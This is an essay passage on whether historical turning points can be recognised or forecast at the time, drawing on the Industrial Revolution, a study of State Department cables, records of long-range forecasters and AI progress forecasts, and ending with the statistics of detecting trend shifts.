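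The two historians disagree less than this suggests. Mokyr accepts that nobody in 1815 could tell whether the progress of manufacturing was temporary or the start of something lasting. Wrigley accepts that Smith, Malthus and Ricardo knew as much as anyone about the new technology. Ricardo added a chapter to his *Principles* about the effect of machines on employment. People could see that some industries were changing quickly, but a change has to last to be a turning point, and they could not yet tell whether these changes would.

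Britain was at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, which made it harder to judge whether its industrial growth would last. Many people suspected that manufacturers owed their success to wartime conditions, and a slump after the peace seemed to confirm this. According to Hardy, people could look back over fifty years and see a lasting transformation only after the economy recovered in the early 1820s. In 1822 the prime minister, Lord Liverpool, told Parliament that anyone returning to the country after leaving it before 1792 would find it "entirely altered". Two years later William Huskisson, the minister responsible for trade, said he knew of nothing in the history of commerce to compare with the rise in cotton exports since 1780. This was about sixty years after the conventional starting date of the Industrial Revolution.

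Over the next two decades, the idea became commonplace. Peter Gaskell attacked factory life in an 1833 book, Edward Baines celebrated the cotton industry in an 1835 book, and Dickens and Disraeli wrote about factory conditions in novels in the 1840s. French and Belgian writers were discussing an "industrial revolution" by the late 1830s, and Friedrich Engels used the phrase in his 1845 account of the English working classes. These writers had an easier task than Smith because growth was much faster after 1830 and the factories had existed for decades.

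Karl Marx and his contemporaries recognised that the economy had reached a turning point, but they could not agree on whether its effects on people would be good or bad. Marx saw how much more the economy could now produce, but he thought most people would get little or no benefit. Living standards then rose across whole populations for more than a century, though unevenly.

These quotations are also a biased sample, because historians found them by looking for people who had described what turned out to be the Industrial Revolution. Combe was right about cotton, but a fair count would also include everyone who wrongly announced a revolution in some trade. Without that count, nobody can say how much weight a similar announcement about AI deserves.

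### Announcements that came at once

People recognised the importance of the atomic bomb immediately. On 6 August 1945, the day the United States bombed Hiroshima, President Truman announced that the release of atomic energy had opened a new era in the understanding of nature. But many well-informed people were wrong about what would follow. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, expected the Soviet Union to take up to twenty years to build a bomb, but it took four. Albert Einstein argued that only a world government could save civilisation. There is still no world government, and nine states now have nuclear weapons, but no state has used one in war since August 1945. Einstein could still be right, since the danger of nuclear war remains.

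Some people came closer, such as the American strategist Bernard Brodie, who wrote in 1946 that the main purpose of armed forces had been to win wars and must now be to prevent them. The nuclear powers largely came to think this way. But in 1946 this was one of several plausible opinions, and nobody could tell from the bomb alone which was correct.

Other turning points that people announced never arrived. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that his listeners' children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear power stations now produce roughly a tenth of the world's electricity, and households still pay for it by the unit they use. Smith's forecast is another example. Leading economists expected for decades, with good reason, that English growth would end, but it didn't.

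In July 1969 President Nixon called the week of the first Moon landing "the greatest week in the history of the world since the Creation". *Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) lists the landing among the events that people considered historic at the time and still do. But it did not begin the age of space settlement that many people expected, and nobody has walked on the Moon since December 1972. People may correctly expect an event to be famous but misjudge its consequences, because an event can be historic without lastingly changing any macrotrend.

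### Danto's ideal chronicler

The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in 1965 that nobody can reliably judge an event's historical significance as it happens. As Risi and colleagues summarise his argument, Danto imagined an "ideal chronicler" who knows everything about the world's present state and whole history, and has an unlimited ability to analyse it. Even this observer, he argued, cannot know how significant an event will turn out to be, because future historians will judge it partly by things that have not happened yet.

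In 1769, James Watt patented an important improvement to the steam engine and Richard Arkwright patented a spinning machine. An ideal chronicler could have described both inventions in perfect detail that year, but could not have recorded that they helped to start the Industrial Revolution, because that depended on what thousands of people did over the following decades. Risi and colleagues give the example of the storming of the Bastille in 1789. To understand its full significance that day, someone would have had to foresee both the rest of the French Revolution and how it would change ideas about who has the right to rule.

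An event's significance can also keep changing long afterwards. For more than a century, coal seemed to be how whole populations escaped poverty. Burning it now also looks like the beginning of climate change, and Wrigley says any final verdict on the Industrial Revolution remains uncertain.

Danto's argument is hard to fault as logic, but it only rules out *knowing* an event's significance from present facts alone. It doesn't rule out a good estimate, because someone who can predict what will follow an event can also predict much of its significance. Within days of the fall of the Bastille, people were describing it as a legitimate act of popular revolution, so they had grasped at least part of its importance. How much Danto's argument matters in practice depends on how predictable later events are, and on whether future historians will care about the same things people care about now.

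### A test on two million diplomatic cables

Risi and colleagues tried to measure this using 1,952,029 cables sent between the US State Department and its posts abroad from 1973 to 1979. They used cables because there is no complete list of events rated both by people at the time and by historians decades later. Most of the cables dealt with routine business such as officials' travel plans. Decades later, government historians selected 1,723 of them (0.09%) for *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official documentary record of American foreign policy, and the researchers treated this selection as the later judgment of which cables were important.

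The researchers also needed to know how important the cables had seemed to the diplomats who wrote them. Nobody had asked the diplomats, so the researchers inferred it from each cable's labels. Two historians who knew the period read hundreds of cables and chose 22 labels that seemed to show importance or the lack of it. They gave each label a positive or negative weight, and a cable's score was the sum of its labels' weights. "Cherokee", for example, raised the score because it meant that the cable needed the attention of the president or the secretary of state. A "secret" classification or an "eyes only" instruction also raised it, while labels for administrative business lowered it.

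The researchers admit that their choice of labels and weights was subjective. The score may also measure the wrong thing, since a diplomat may mark a cable as secret or urgent without thinking anyone will care about it in thirty years.

The team trained a machine learning model on the cables from 1973 to 1978 to stand in for Danto's chronicler. The model was a series of decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the earlier ones. It used thousands of features of each cable, including its labels and its subject matter, which another program had sorted into 500 topics. It learned from the historians' selections which features tended to go with inclusion in the official record. The researchers then ran it on the cables from 1979, whose selections it had not been trained on.

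The researchers gave the model some advantages that nobody in 1979 had. It learned from selections that historians made only decades later. The team also chose the cut-off for calling a cable "historic" by finding the one that gave the best results, for both the model and the diplomats' score. Historians selected 168 of the 321,654 cables from 1979, and these were the results:

| | Diplomats' score | Trained model |
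|---|---|---|
| Cables predicted to be historic | 770 | 200 |
| Hits (historians selected them) | 17 | 27 |
| False alarms (historians did not) | 753 | 173 |
| Misses (selected, but not predicted) | 151 | 141 |
| Precision | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| Recall | 10.1% | 16.1% |

Precision is the share of positive predictions that prove right. For the diplomats' score, it is 17 out of 770, so about 98 of every 100 cables it flagged were false alarms. Recall is the share of real cases that a method predicts, which for the score is 17 out of 168. The model did better on both measures but still missed about five out of six of the cables that historians later chose.

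Both did far better than chance. Of the 770 cables from 1979 picked using the diplomats' score, 17 were among the historians' choices, whereas a random draw of 770 would have included fewer than one on average. Historians were four percentage points more likely to choose the highest-scoring cables than the lowest-scoring ones. Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019) calls this a weak link, but four points is a large difference when historians chose only 0.09% of all the cables.

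The score and the model found only three of the same cables, and together they found 41 of the 168. Nearly all of the score's 25 most confident false alarms were secret, and many were marked urgent. The top two concerned sensitive contacts with foreign leaders. The model relied more on a cable's subject. It ranked "Passing the Torch: Saddam Is Solidly In Charge" in the top 0.03%, although the cable had no urgent marking or limits on who could read it.

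One of the model's worst misses was a cable about the State Department's policy against hiring gay people. The diplomats had labelled it administrative and left it unclassified. Scholars can now see it as part of an important moment in the history of gay rights. It was the only cable of its kind that historians selected from those seven years, so the model had no similar example to learn from.

### Why rarity causes false alarms

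Most of the false alarms occur because historic cables are so rare. For every 1979 cable that historians chose, they passed over about 1,914. The diplomats' score wrongly flagged only 0.23% of the cables historians passed over, but there were 321,486 of those, so it produced 753 false alarms. It correctly flagged 10.1% of the historic cables, which was only 17.

The next table shows what would happen if the score's error rates and the 168 historic cables stayed the same but the number of other cables changed.

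| Other cables for each historic one | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 0.4 | 98% |
| 50 | 17 | 20 | 46% |
| 100 | 17 | 39 | 30% |
| 1,914 (as in 1979) | 17 | 753 | 2.2% |

The score distinguishes the two kinds of cable equally well in every row. Even an excellent observer would have the same trouble. Someone who recognised all 168 historic cables and wrongly picked out only one in a thousand of the rest would still raise about 321 false alarms, so about two out of three of the cables they picked out would not be historic.

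Risi and colleagues found the same pattern when they mixed the historic cables from all seven years with different numbers of other cables. They measured performance by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which runs from 0 to 1. The diplomats' score had an F1 of 0.86 with one other cable for each historic one, 0.33 with fifty, 0.24 with a hundred and 0.05 with the full collection. Even the 0.86 is less impressive than it looks, because calling every cable historic would give an F1 of 0.67 on an even mix. On the 1979 cables, F1 works out at 0.04 for the diplomats' score and 0.15 for the model.

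An observer who announces only the surest cases can raise fewer false alarms, but will usually miss more real turning points. Accepting more false alarms allows an observer to miss fewer. *Scientific American* reports that a version of the model could discard 96% of the cables while keeping 80% of those that historians chose. For 1979, that would leave nearly 13,000 cables, of which about 134 were historic. Such a list would be very useful to an archivist, but a newspaper that called every cable on it historic would be wrong 99% of the time.

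### From cables to turning points

Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was "substantively correct", but say their results contradict the idea that nothing about history can be predicted. Their result may somewhat understate the model's performance, because the historians' selection is an imperfect standard. Historians did not read all of the nearly two million cables, and when many cables covered the same negotiation, they probably chose only a few. The researchers read the model's 173 false alarms and found that 83 were on the same subjects as its hits. If those count as correct, the model's precision rises from 13.5% to 55%, but its recall stays at 16% because it still missed 141 of the cables that historians chose. The researchers did not test how often a second team of historians would have made the same choices.

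People at the time also did better on the largest events. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables from the whole period were about its most important events, including the Iranian Revolution, the second US-Soviet treaty to limit strategic arms, Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia and the civil war in El Salvador. This is encouraging if an AI turning point would be as large and obvious as the Iranian Revolution. But these were all political or military events that governments were watching closely, unlike the slow growth of British output after 1760. Diplomats could also see that the Iranian Revolution was important without knowing what it would lead to, as people in 1945 could with the atomic bomb.

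A cable describes something that has happened or is happening, whereas evidence of a trend keeps accumulating for years, which makes the trend easier to recognise eventually. Someone unsure about British manufacturing in 1815 could look again in 1822 and have a better answer. But the later evidence doesn't help anyone who needs to decide early.

There are also far fewer candidate turning points than diplomatic cables, so the rarity of real ones should be less of a problem. But most of the cables were easy to dismiss because they covered routine matters such as embassy parties, while the technologies that people propose as turning points all look impressive. Suppose that one of twenty such technologies will change the growth of the world economy, and that an observer has an 80% chance of recognising it and a 20% chance of being wrongly convinced by each of the others. On average, the observer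 will be wrongly convinced by nearly four of the nineteen, so only about one in six of the turning points they announce will be real.

The observer would also have far fewer examples to learn from than the model had. Before being applied to the cables of 1979, the model was trained on 1,555 cables that historians had already chosen. Anyone trying to recognise a change in the growth of the world economy has only two or three past cases, and the next change may differ from them as much as the cable about gay employees differed from the rest.

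## How have forecasters tried to foresee long-run change, and how often were they right?

Long-range forecasters usually look ten years or more ahead, whereas the diplomats who labelled those cables were judging events that had already happened. Danto's argument doesn't rule out good estimates of events that far ahead, and past forecasts should show whether people can make them. Since the 1960s forecasters have published many predictions for dates that have now passed, but surprisingly few are easy to score.

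### Five ways to forecast

Many forecasters extrapolate a trend by measuring how fast a quantity has been changing and assuming it will keep changing in much the same way. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, quotes a forecast from 1980 that the world's population would rise from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The population reached about 6.15 billion, so the forecast was only about 3% too high. Population suits this method because it changes slowly, and most people who will be alive in twenty years are already alive.

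Newer industries are harder to forecast. Another of Muehlhauser's examples is a 1967 forecast that installed power in the European Economic Community would grow a hundredfold, from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. Given the size of the figures, this must mean nuclear power. In 2000 the European Union had only about 120,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity, even though it had more than twice as many members as the Community had in 1967. Demand for electricity had grown more slowly than planners expected, and several governments had turned against nuclear power.

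A forecast can also come close to the right level while misjudging the change, which matters more for identifying turning points. In 1972 someone predicted that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000. The true figure was about 369, so the error was again 3%. But the level in 1972 was already about 327, so the forecast implied a rise of 53 and the actual rise was 42. The predicted change was about a quarter too large.

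In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, an organiser polls experts in rounds. The experts first answer separately. The organiser then shows them an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and asks them to revise their own. This pools their knowledge without letting the most senior or talkative person sway the group. In a well-known RAND study from 1964, experts expected a central store of data with wide access to come into use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that this apparent forecast of the internet came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means access for thousands, millions or billions of people. Another forecast from 1964, of "high-IQ machines" by 2000, is hard to judge because it is unclear whether a chess computer counts.

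Scenario writers describe several possible futures in detail so that planners can ask how they would cope with each. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, made the method famous with *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book he wrote with Anthony Wiener. They began with a "surprise-free" projection, which continued the trends of the time, and then varied it. They explained that the surprise-free future might be the most probable of a thousand possible futures and still have much less than a one in a hundred chance of happening. The Soviet Union was one of two superpowers in their standard world for 2000, but it broke up in 1991.

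Kahn and Wiener did warn their readers that over any period of decades at least one historical turning point, and probably several, would divert current trends, and that one could come at any moment. In the book's introduction, the sociologist Daniel Bell said that nobody can predict "what historians call 'turning points'" in the lives of nations. Scenarios may well help people prepare for surprises, but they are not evidence that anyone can predict a particular one.

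Some scenario exercises don't try to predict. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in Washington where the organisers gave twelve participants two scenarios for 2045 in which people flourish with the help of AI. The participants then worked out what must have happened between 2025 and 2030 to bring them about. This method, called backcasting, can suggest useful policies, but nobody can score it, because the organisers choose the future for being desirable.

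Other analysts scan widely for early signs of change. The US National Intelligence Council, which does long-range analysis for the country's intelligence agencies, has done this since 1997 in its *Global Trends* reports. The 2008 edition, which looked ahead to 2025, described how a new and highly transmissible respiratory disease might cause a pandemic. It said the disease would probably emerge where many people live close to animals, such as parts of China or Southeast Asia. Covid-19 fitted this description eleven years later. But the council presented the pandemic as one possibility among many and gave no probability, so it is hard to judge how much credit the warning deserves.

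In a scored tournament, organisers put the same precisely worded questions to many people, ask for probabilities, and score the answers once they know the outcomes. In one such test, organisers asked in 1988 and 1997 whether various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 25 years. India, Pakistan and North Korea did. Specialists in nuclear weapons had given these three an average probability of 72%, compared with 9% for the countries that did not. Of the five methods, only this one routinely produces forecasts that other people can score properly.

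### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

*The Year 2000* also listed 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Richard Albright scored them in 2002. Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each prediction on a five-point scale, and he counted a prediction as accurate if its average grade was at least "Okay", the second best. About 45 of the 100 met this standard.

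| Predictions with the best ratings | Predictions with the worst ratings |
|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication, both local and worldwide | Human hibernation for months or years |
| Widespread business use of computers | Nuclear explosives for mining, excavation and power |
| Satellite broadcasts straight to people's homes | Cheap and fairly effective ground-based missile defence |
| Many uses for lasers | Human hibernation for hours or days |

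Whether 45% is good depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that a responsible person could argue that each innovation was very likely, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. If they meant that about 90 of the innovations would arrive, they were far too confident.

Muehlhauser considers a more charitable reading, in which Kahn and Wiener thought only that most of the items had a good chance. Even on this reading, they expected nearly twice as many of the innovations as actually arrived. They followed the list with 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range, five to one in favour, is a probability of 83%, so they must have thought that each item on the main list was more likely than that.

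The 45% score is rough. Albright's experts differed greatly in how many predictions they thought had come true, and they agreed least on the vaguely worded ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". We also can't compare Kahn and Wiener's score with that of other experts, because nobody in 1967 asked other experts about the same 100 innovations. If most engineers already expected businesses to use computers everywhere, Kahn and Wiener deserve little credit for predicting it.

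### Larger collections and famous futurists

In 2013 Fye and three colleagues scored a larger collection of technology forecasts from many sources to find what made some more accurate than others. Forecasts did better when they had shorter horizons or used quantitative methods such as extrapolation. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods gave the most accurate dates. Forecasts about computers and robots did better than those about other technologies, which fits Kahn and Wiener's successes. Unlike Kahn and Wiener, these forecasters predicted events too late about as often as too early.

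Muehlhauser admired Fye and colleagues' openness, but he was not convinced by the random guesses they used for comparison. He commissioned Mullins, a member of the team, to do a follow-up study of only long-range forecasts. Mullins registered the plan in advance and published the results in 2018, but Muehlhauser found those hard to learn from too. Even precise forecasts were sometimes difficult to check. For example, someone predicted in 1967 that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000. Mullins found two sources for the true figure, but their numbers differed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

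In 2022, two reviews of famous people's predictions reached opposite conclusions. Arb Research, a small consultancy, scored the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein at Karnofsky's request. Heinlein did much worse than Asimov, but Karnofsky concluded that the record of futurists looked fine overall. The writers often made their predictions casually and decades ahead, yet enough came true to suggest that long-range forecasting is not hopeless. Dan Luu, a software engineer, reviewed professional futurists such as Ray Kurzweil and Michio Kaku and found that most had very poor records.

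Karnofsky and Luu disagreed partly because they looked at different forecasters, but Luu also objected to Karnofsky's standard. He thought the scoring of the writers had been too generous to vague predictions. He also argued that anyone planning to spend years of work or large sums of money based on a forecast needs much better evidence than "not hopeless". Karnofsky was asking whether people can foresee anything at all decades ahead, and a forecaster who is right half the time could be enough to show that. Luu was asking whether people can do it reliably enough to act on, which may require a better record.

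### Why old predictions teach so little

After reviewing such studies, Muehlhauser concluded that we can learn very little from past forecasts about whether long-range forecasting works. The most obvious reason is vague wording. In 1983 a forecaster predicted that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not make up a "significant number" of farms by 2000, without saying how large or how many. Two judges could agree on all the facts and still score that forecast differently.

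Most old forecasts also don't state the forecaster's confidence as a number. They use words such as "possibly" or "likely", which different readers take to mean very different probabilities. Without numbers, it is hard to tell whether a forecaster was overconfident. Someone whose predictions come true half the time judged their own knowledge well if they gave each one a 50% chance, but was badly overconfident if they gave each one 90%.

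Without a baseline for comparison, nobody can tell how hard the predictions were. Anyone can be right nearly every time by predicting that the world's population will be above five billion in ten years, or seem to judge probabilities perfectly by saying that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. To show skill, a forecaster has to do better on the same questions than a simple baseline, such as a straight-line extrapolation or a poll of educated non-experts. Researchers can occasionally reconstruct an extrapolation afterwards, but they can't run the poll afterwards.

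Muehlhauser adds that forecasters had little reason to try hard, since nobody seems to have planned to check the results of most of the exercises. When one group did better than another, researchers usually couldn't tell whether this was because of its method, knowledge or choice of questions. People who argue about long-range forecasting therefore tend to rely on anecdotes about forecasters who turned out to be right or wrong.

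### A test that took 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided the worst of these problems by asking for probabilities on precise questions and then waiting for the outcomes. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports the results of forecasts he collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or other actors would officially declare itself a nuclear power, with a verifiable test to prove it, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chances of 40 possible border changes and secessions.

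Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers mainly with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 90% forecast therefore scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all their forecasts. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

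Forecasters can easily score much better than 0.25 on rare events. The answer was yes within 25 years for five of the 42 questions about nuclear weapons (12%), so a person who answered 0% every time would have scored 0.12. Tetlock and colleagues compared their forecasters with this "no change" rule. They also used a rule that was harder to beat, which always gives the true base rate, though nobody could have known that rate in advance.

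| | No change | True base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

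Over all three periods, nuclear specialists averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057. The specialists' advantage came mainly from telling the dangerous cases from the safe ones, not from predicting trouble everywhere. When they gave an event a chance above 50%, it failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others.

On borders, the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, so expertise gave no advantage. Forecasters' errors also grew two and a half times as fast over time as they did on the nuclear questions. A plausible explanation is that a country needs many years to build a bomb, and specialists can recognise the reactors and research programmes that come first. Borders often move because of a war or the collapse of a government, which give less warning. Even so, after 25 years both groups' forecasts were slightly more accurate than forecasts based only on the true base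 rate, so they had some idea of which borders were at risk.

In their 25-year forecasts, the forecasters overestimated the chance of new nuclear powers by about 6 percentage points on average and underestimated the chance of border changes by about 3. Averaging several people's forecasts reduced the errors, and helped most at 25 years.

This is the best long-range test completed so far, but it is very small. Only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were nuclear specialists, and nine of the 34 were specialists on borders. They counted as specialists based on their own descriptions of their careers and, in 1997, on having written about the subject. The forecasters also had to answer quickly on a scale with steps of 10 percentage points, so anyone who thought a country had a 3% chance of building a bomb had to round down to zero. Zeros made up 65% of all answers.

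The number of events was even smaller. The statistical comparison of specialists with the others on nuclear weapons has 126 cases, one for each combination of country, survey year and time period. But only three countries changed their status, so the specialists' advantage depends heavily on their having worried more than others about India, Pakistan and North Korea. If one of these governments had decided differently, the result could have been quite different. The specialists did keep their lead when Tetlock and colleagues tested some alternative histories, including one in which Iran got the bomb.

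Tetlock and his co-authors also gave forecasters a fair chance by choosing questions about things that change slowly, with between 5% and 25% of cases changing over 25 years. This ruled out questions that were too hard, such as who would be US president 25 years later, or too easy, such as whether Iceland would build a nuclear bomb. They admit that the questions they chose were still fairly easy and that the period was calm. The results show that people can sometimes foresee slow changes of a familiar kind a generation ahead, but a turning point in a macrotrend is not a familiar kind of change, though it may also happen slowly.

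In a quiet period, scores favour forecasters who said that nothing would happen, and a single great shock would reverse the ranking. In 1997, for example, nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, while the other forecasters put it at 13%. None was used, so the specialists scored better. If one had been used before 2007, the specialists' Brier score across the 10- and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

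Forecasters also have trouble judging how risk adds up over time. If an event has a constant 1% chance each year, independent of other years, its chance over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If it has a 20% chance every five years, its chance over 25 years is 67%. People who gave an event at least a 10% chance in the first five years mostly raised their estimates too little for later dates. Someone who sees a real chance of a turning point this decade could make the same mistake and underestimate the chance of one by mid-century.

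### How forecasts of AI have turned out

Early forecasts of AI were far too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Recent forecasters have more often underestimated how fast AI would progress.

The clearest evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to start, ran it from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and the rest were "superforecasters", who had been unusually accurate on shorter-range questions. Working first alone and then in teams, they answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about threats to humanity by 2100. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

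By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The table shows the average chance that each group had given to what AI systems then achieved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
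| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four, the superforecasters by more. The four mistakes are not independent, since anyone who underestimated language models in general would have got all of them wrong. But the same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't cautious about all new inventions. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

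Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat the rule that continued the current trend.

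The organisers had hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose long-term views to trust, but so far it hasn't. People who did well on the 38 questions were no more or less worried about the risks to humanity by 2100 than people who did badly. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI. Four months of argument barely changed either group's views. The researchers suspect that people look harder for evidence that confirms their beliefs when they couldn't be proved wrong until far in the future.

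Forecasters who follow AI closely have done better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey of 421 people, whose median forecasts for five AI tests were mostly close. The median forecast for the top score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best AI got 40.7%. The forecast was too high for a set of programming problems (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and too low for a set of computer security tasks (62% forecast, 82% actual).

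The same people were less accurate about AI's effects outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who came third, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. The forecasters underestimated revenue even though half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

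Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also regularly surveyed AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the industry, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the experts mostly expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. The experts also disagreed widely with one another. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

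Some of the panel's near-term forecasts proved too low within weeks. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. But one reader pointed out that this meant only five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had between them already solved three.

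The panel was closer in the spring of 2026. Its experts predicted how long a software task AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of that year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the survey opened on 20 April, the figure was 1.5 hours according to METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the rise that the experts expected over eight months had been measured in less than three weeks.

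The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's forecasts of artificial general intelligence from the same round. The institute defined this as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median expert expects that agreement in 2050, with a 25% chance of it by 2039, and the median superforecaster expects it in 2047.

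The panel also answered a question related to Karnofsky's definition. The experts gave AI a 24% chance of having an impact by 2040 comparable to agriculture and an 11% chance of one comparable to the rise of humans, which makes a 35% chance of an impact at least as important as agriculture. They gave another 35% to an impact more like that of electricity. The experts and superforecasters who had answered the same question nine months earlier had both raised their estimates of AI's importance on average, the superforecasters by more.

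AI Impacts has asked a larger group, researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022, and by 2047 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The wording of the question made a larger difference than the release of ChatGPT. AI Impacts also asked in 2023 when machines could fully automate every occupation, which should happen at about the same time, and the answer was 2116. This gap of about seven decades suggests that the respondents had not thought carefully about the dates.

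The dates on Metaculus also moved earlier between 2020 and 2024. A forecaster who weighs the evidence well should be as likely to move a date later as earlier, because anyone who expects to move it earlier next year should move it now. Repeated revisions in one direction suggest that forecasters were too slow to take account of progress, as they were on the mathematics tests. But they may also have been following each other, or overreacting to a few striking products. If machines that can do every task don't arrive until 2070, researchers' forecasts from 2016 will have been closer than those from 2023.

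## How soon does a change of trend show in the data?

Someone who can't predict a turning point may still recognise it soon after it starts, before most of its effects arrive. How soon depends mainly on how large the change is compared with normal fluctuations.

Suppose an economy's yearly growth has long varied around a known average by a typical amount σ (its standard deviation), and the average then shifts by Δ. After one year nobody can tell a small shift from a good year. Over more years good and bad luck partly cancel out, and the average of n years typically strays from the true average by about σ/√n, which statisticians call the standard error. By a common rule of thumb, a result stands out once it is two standard errors away from the old average. A shift of Δ reaches that point when Δ = 2σ/√n, which rearranges to:

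n = (2σ/Δ)²

The table uses σ = 1.5 percentage points, a plausible figure for productivity growth in a rich country.

| Shift in yearly growth | Years until it stands out |
|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 100 |
| 0.5 points | 36 |
| 1 point | 9 |
| 2 points | 2 to 3 |
| 10 points | Less than 1 |

A shift in growth half as large takes four times as long to detect. The shift in the top row is about the size of the one during the first Industrial Revolution. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, estimated English growth rises from 2% to 5% per decade, a shift of 0.3 percentage points a year. An observer in 1760 with perfect figures would have had to wait until about 1860 to detect it, and probably longer, because harvests made growth vary a great deal.

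At the other extreme, growth of 30% a year, the threshold some economists set for calling AI transformative, would be obvious from the first annual figures. Economists would therefore notice an explosive change much sooner than an ordinary one. But an economy growing at that rate doubles in under three years, so even a year's delay would use up much of the time available to respond.

The formula understates the wait. After nine years, a one-point shift has only an even chance of having crossed the line, because luck is as likely to have lowered the average as raised it. An 80% chance takes about 18 years. The formula also assumes that the observer knows the old average exactly. If they estimate it from 30 years of earlier data, the nine years become 13, and a half-point shift never stands out however long they wait, because that estimate is too uncertain.

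Growth may also speed up gradually. If it rises by a tenth of a percentage point every year, the change takes about 15 years to stand out, and by then growth is 1.5 points higher. Checking more series also leads to more false alarms. Chance alone puts the result for an unchanged series past two standard errors about one time in twenty, so an economist who checks forty such series should expect about two false alarms.

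### Steam, electric motors and computers

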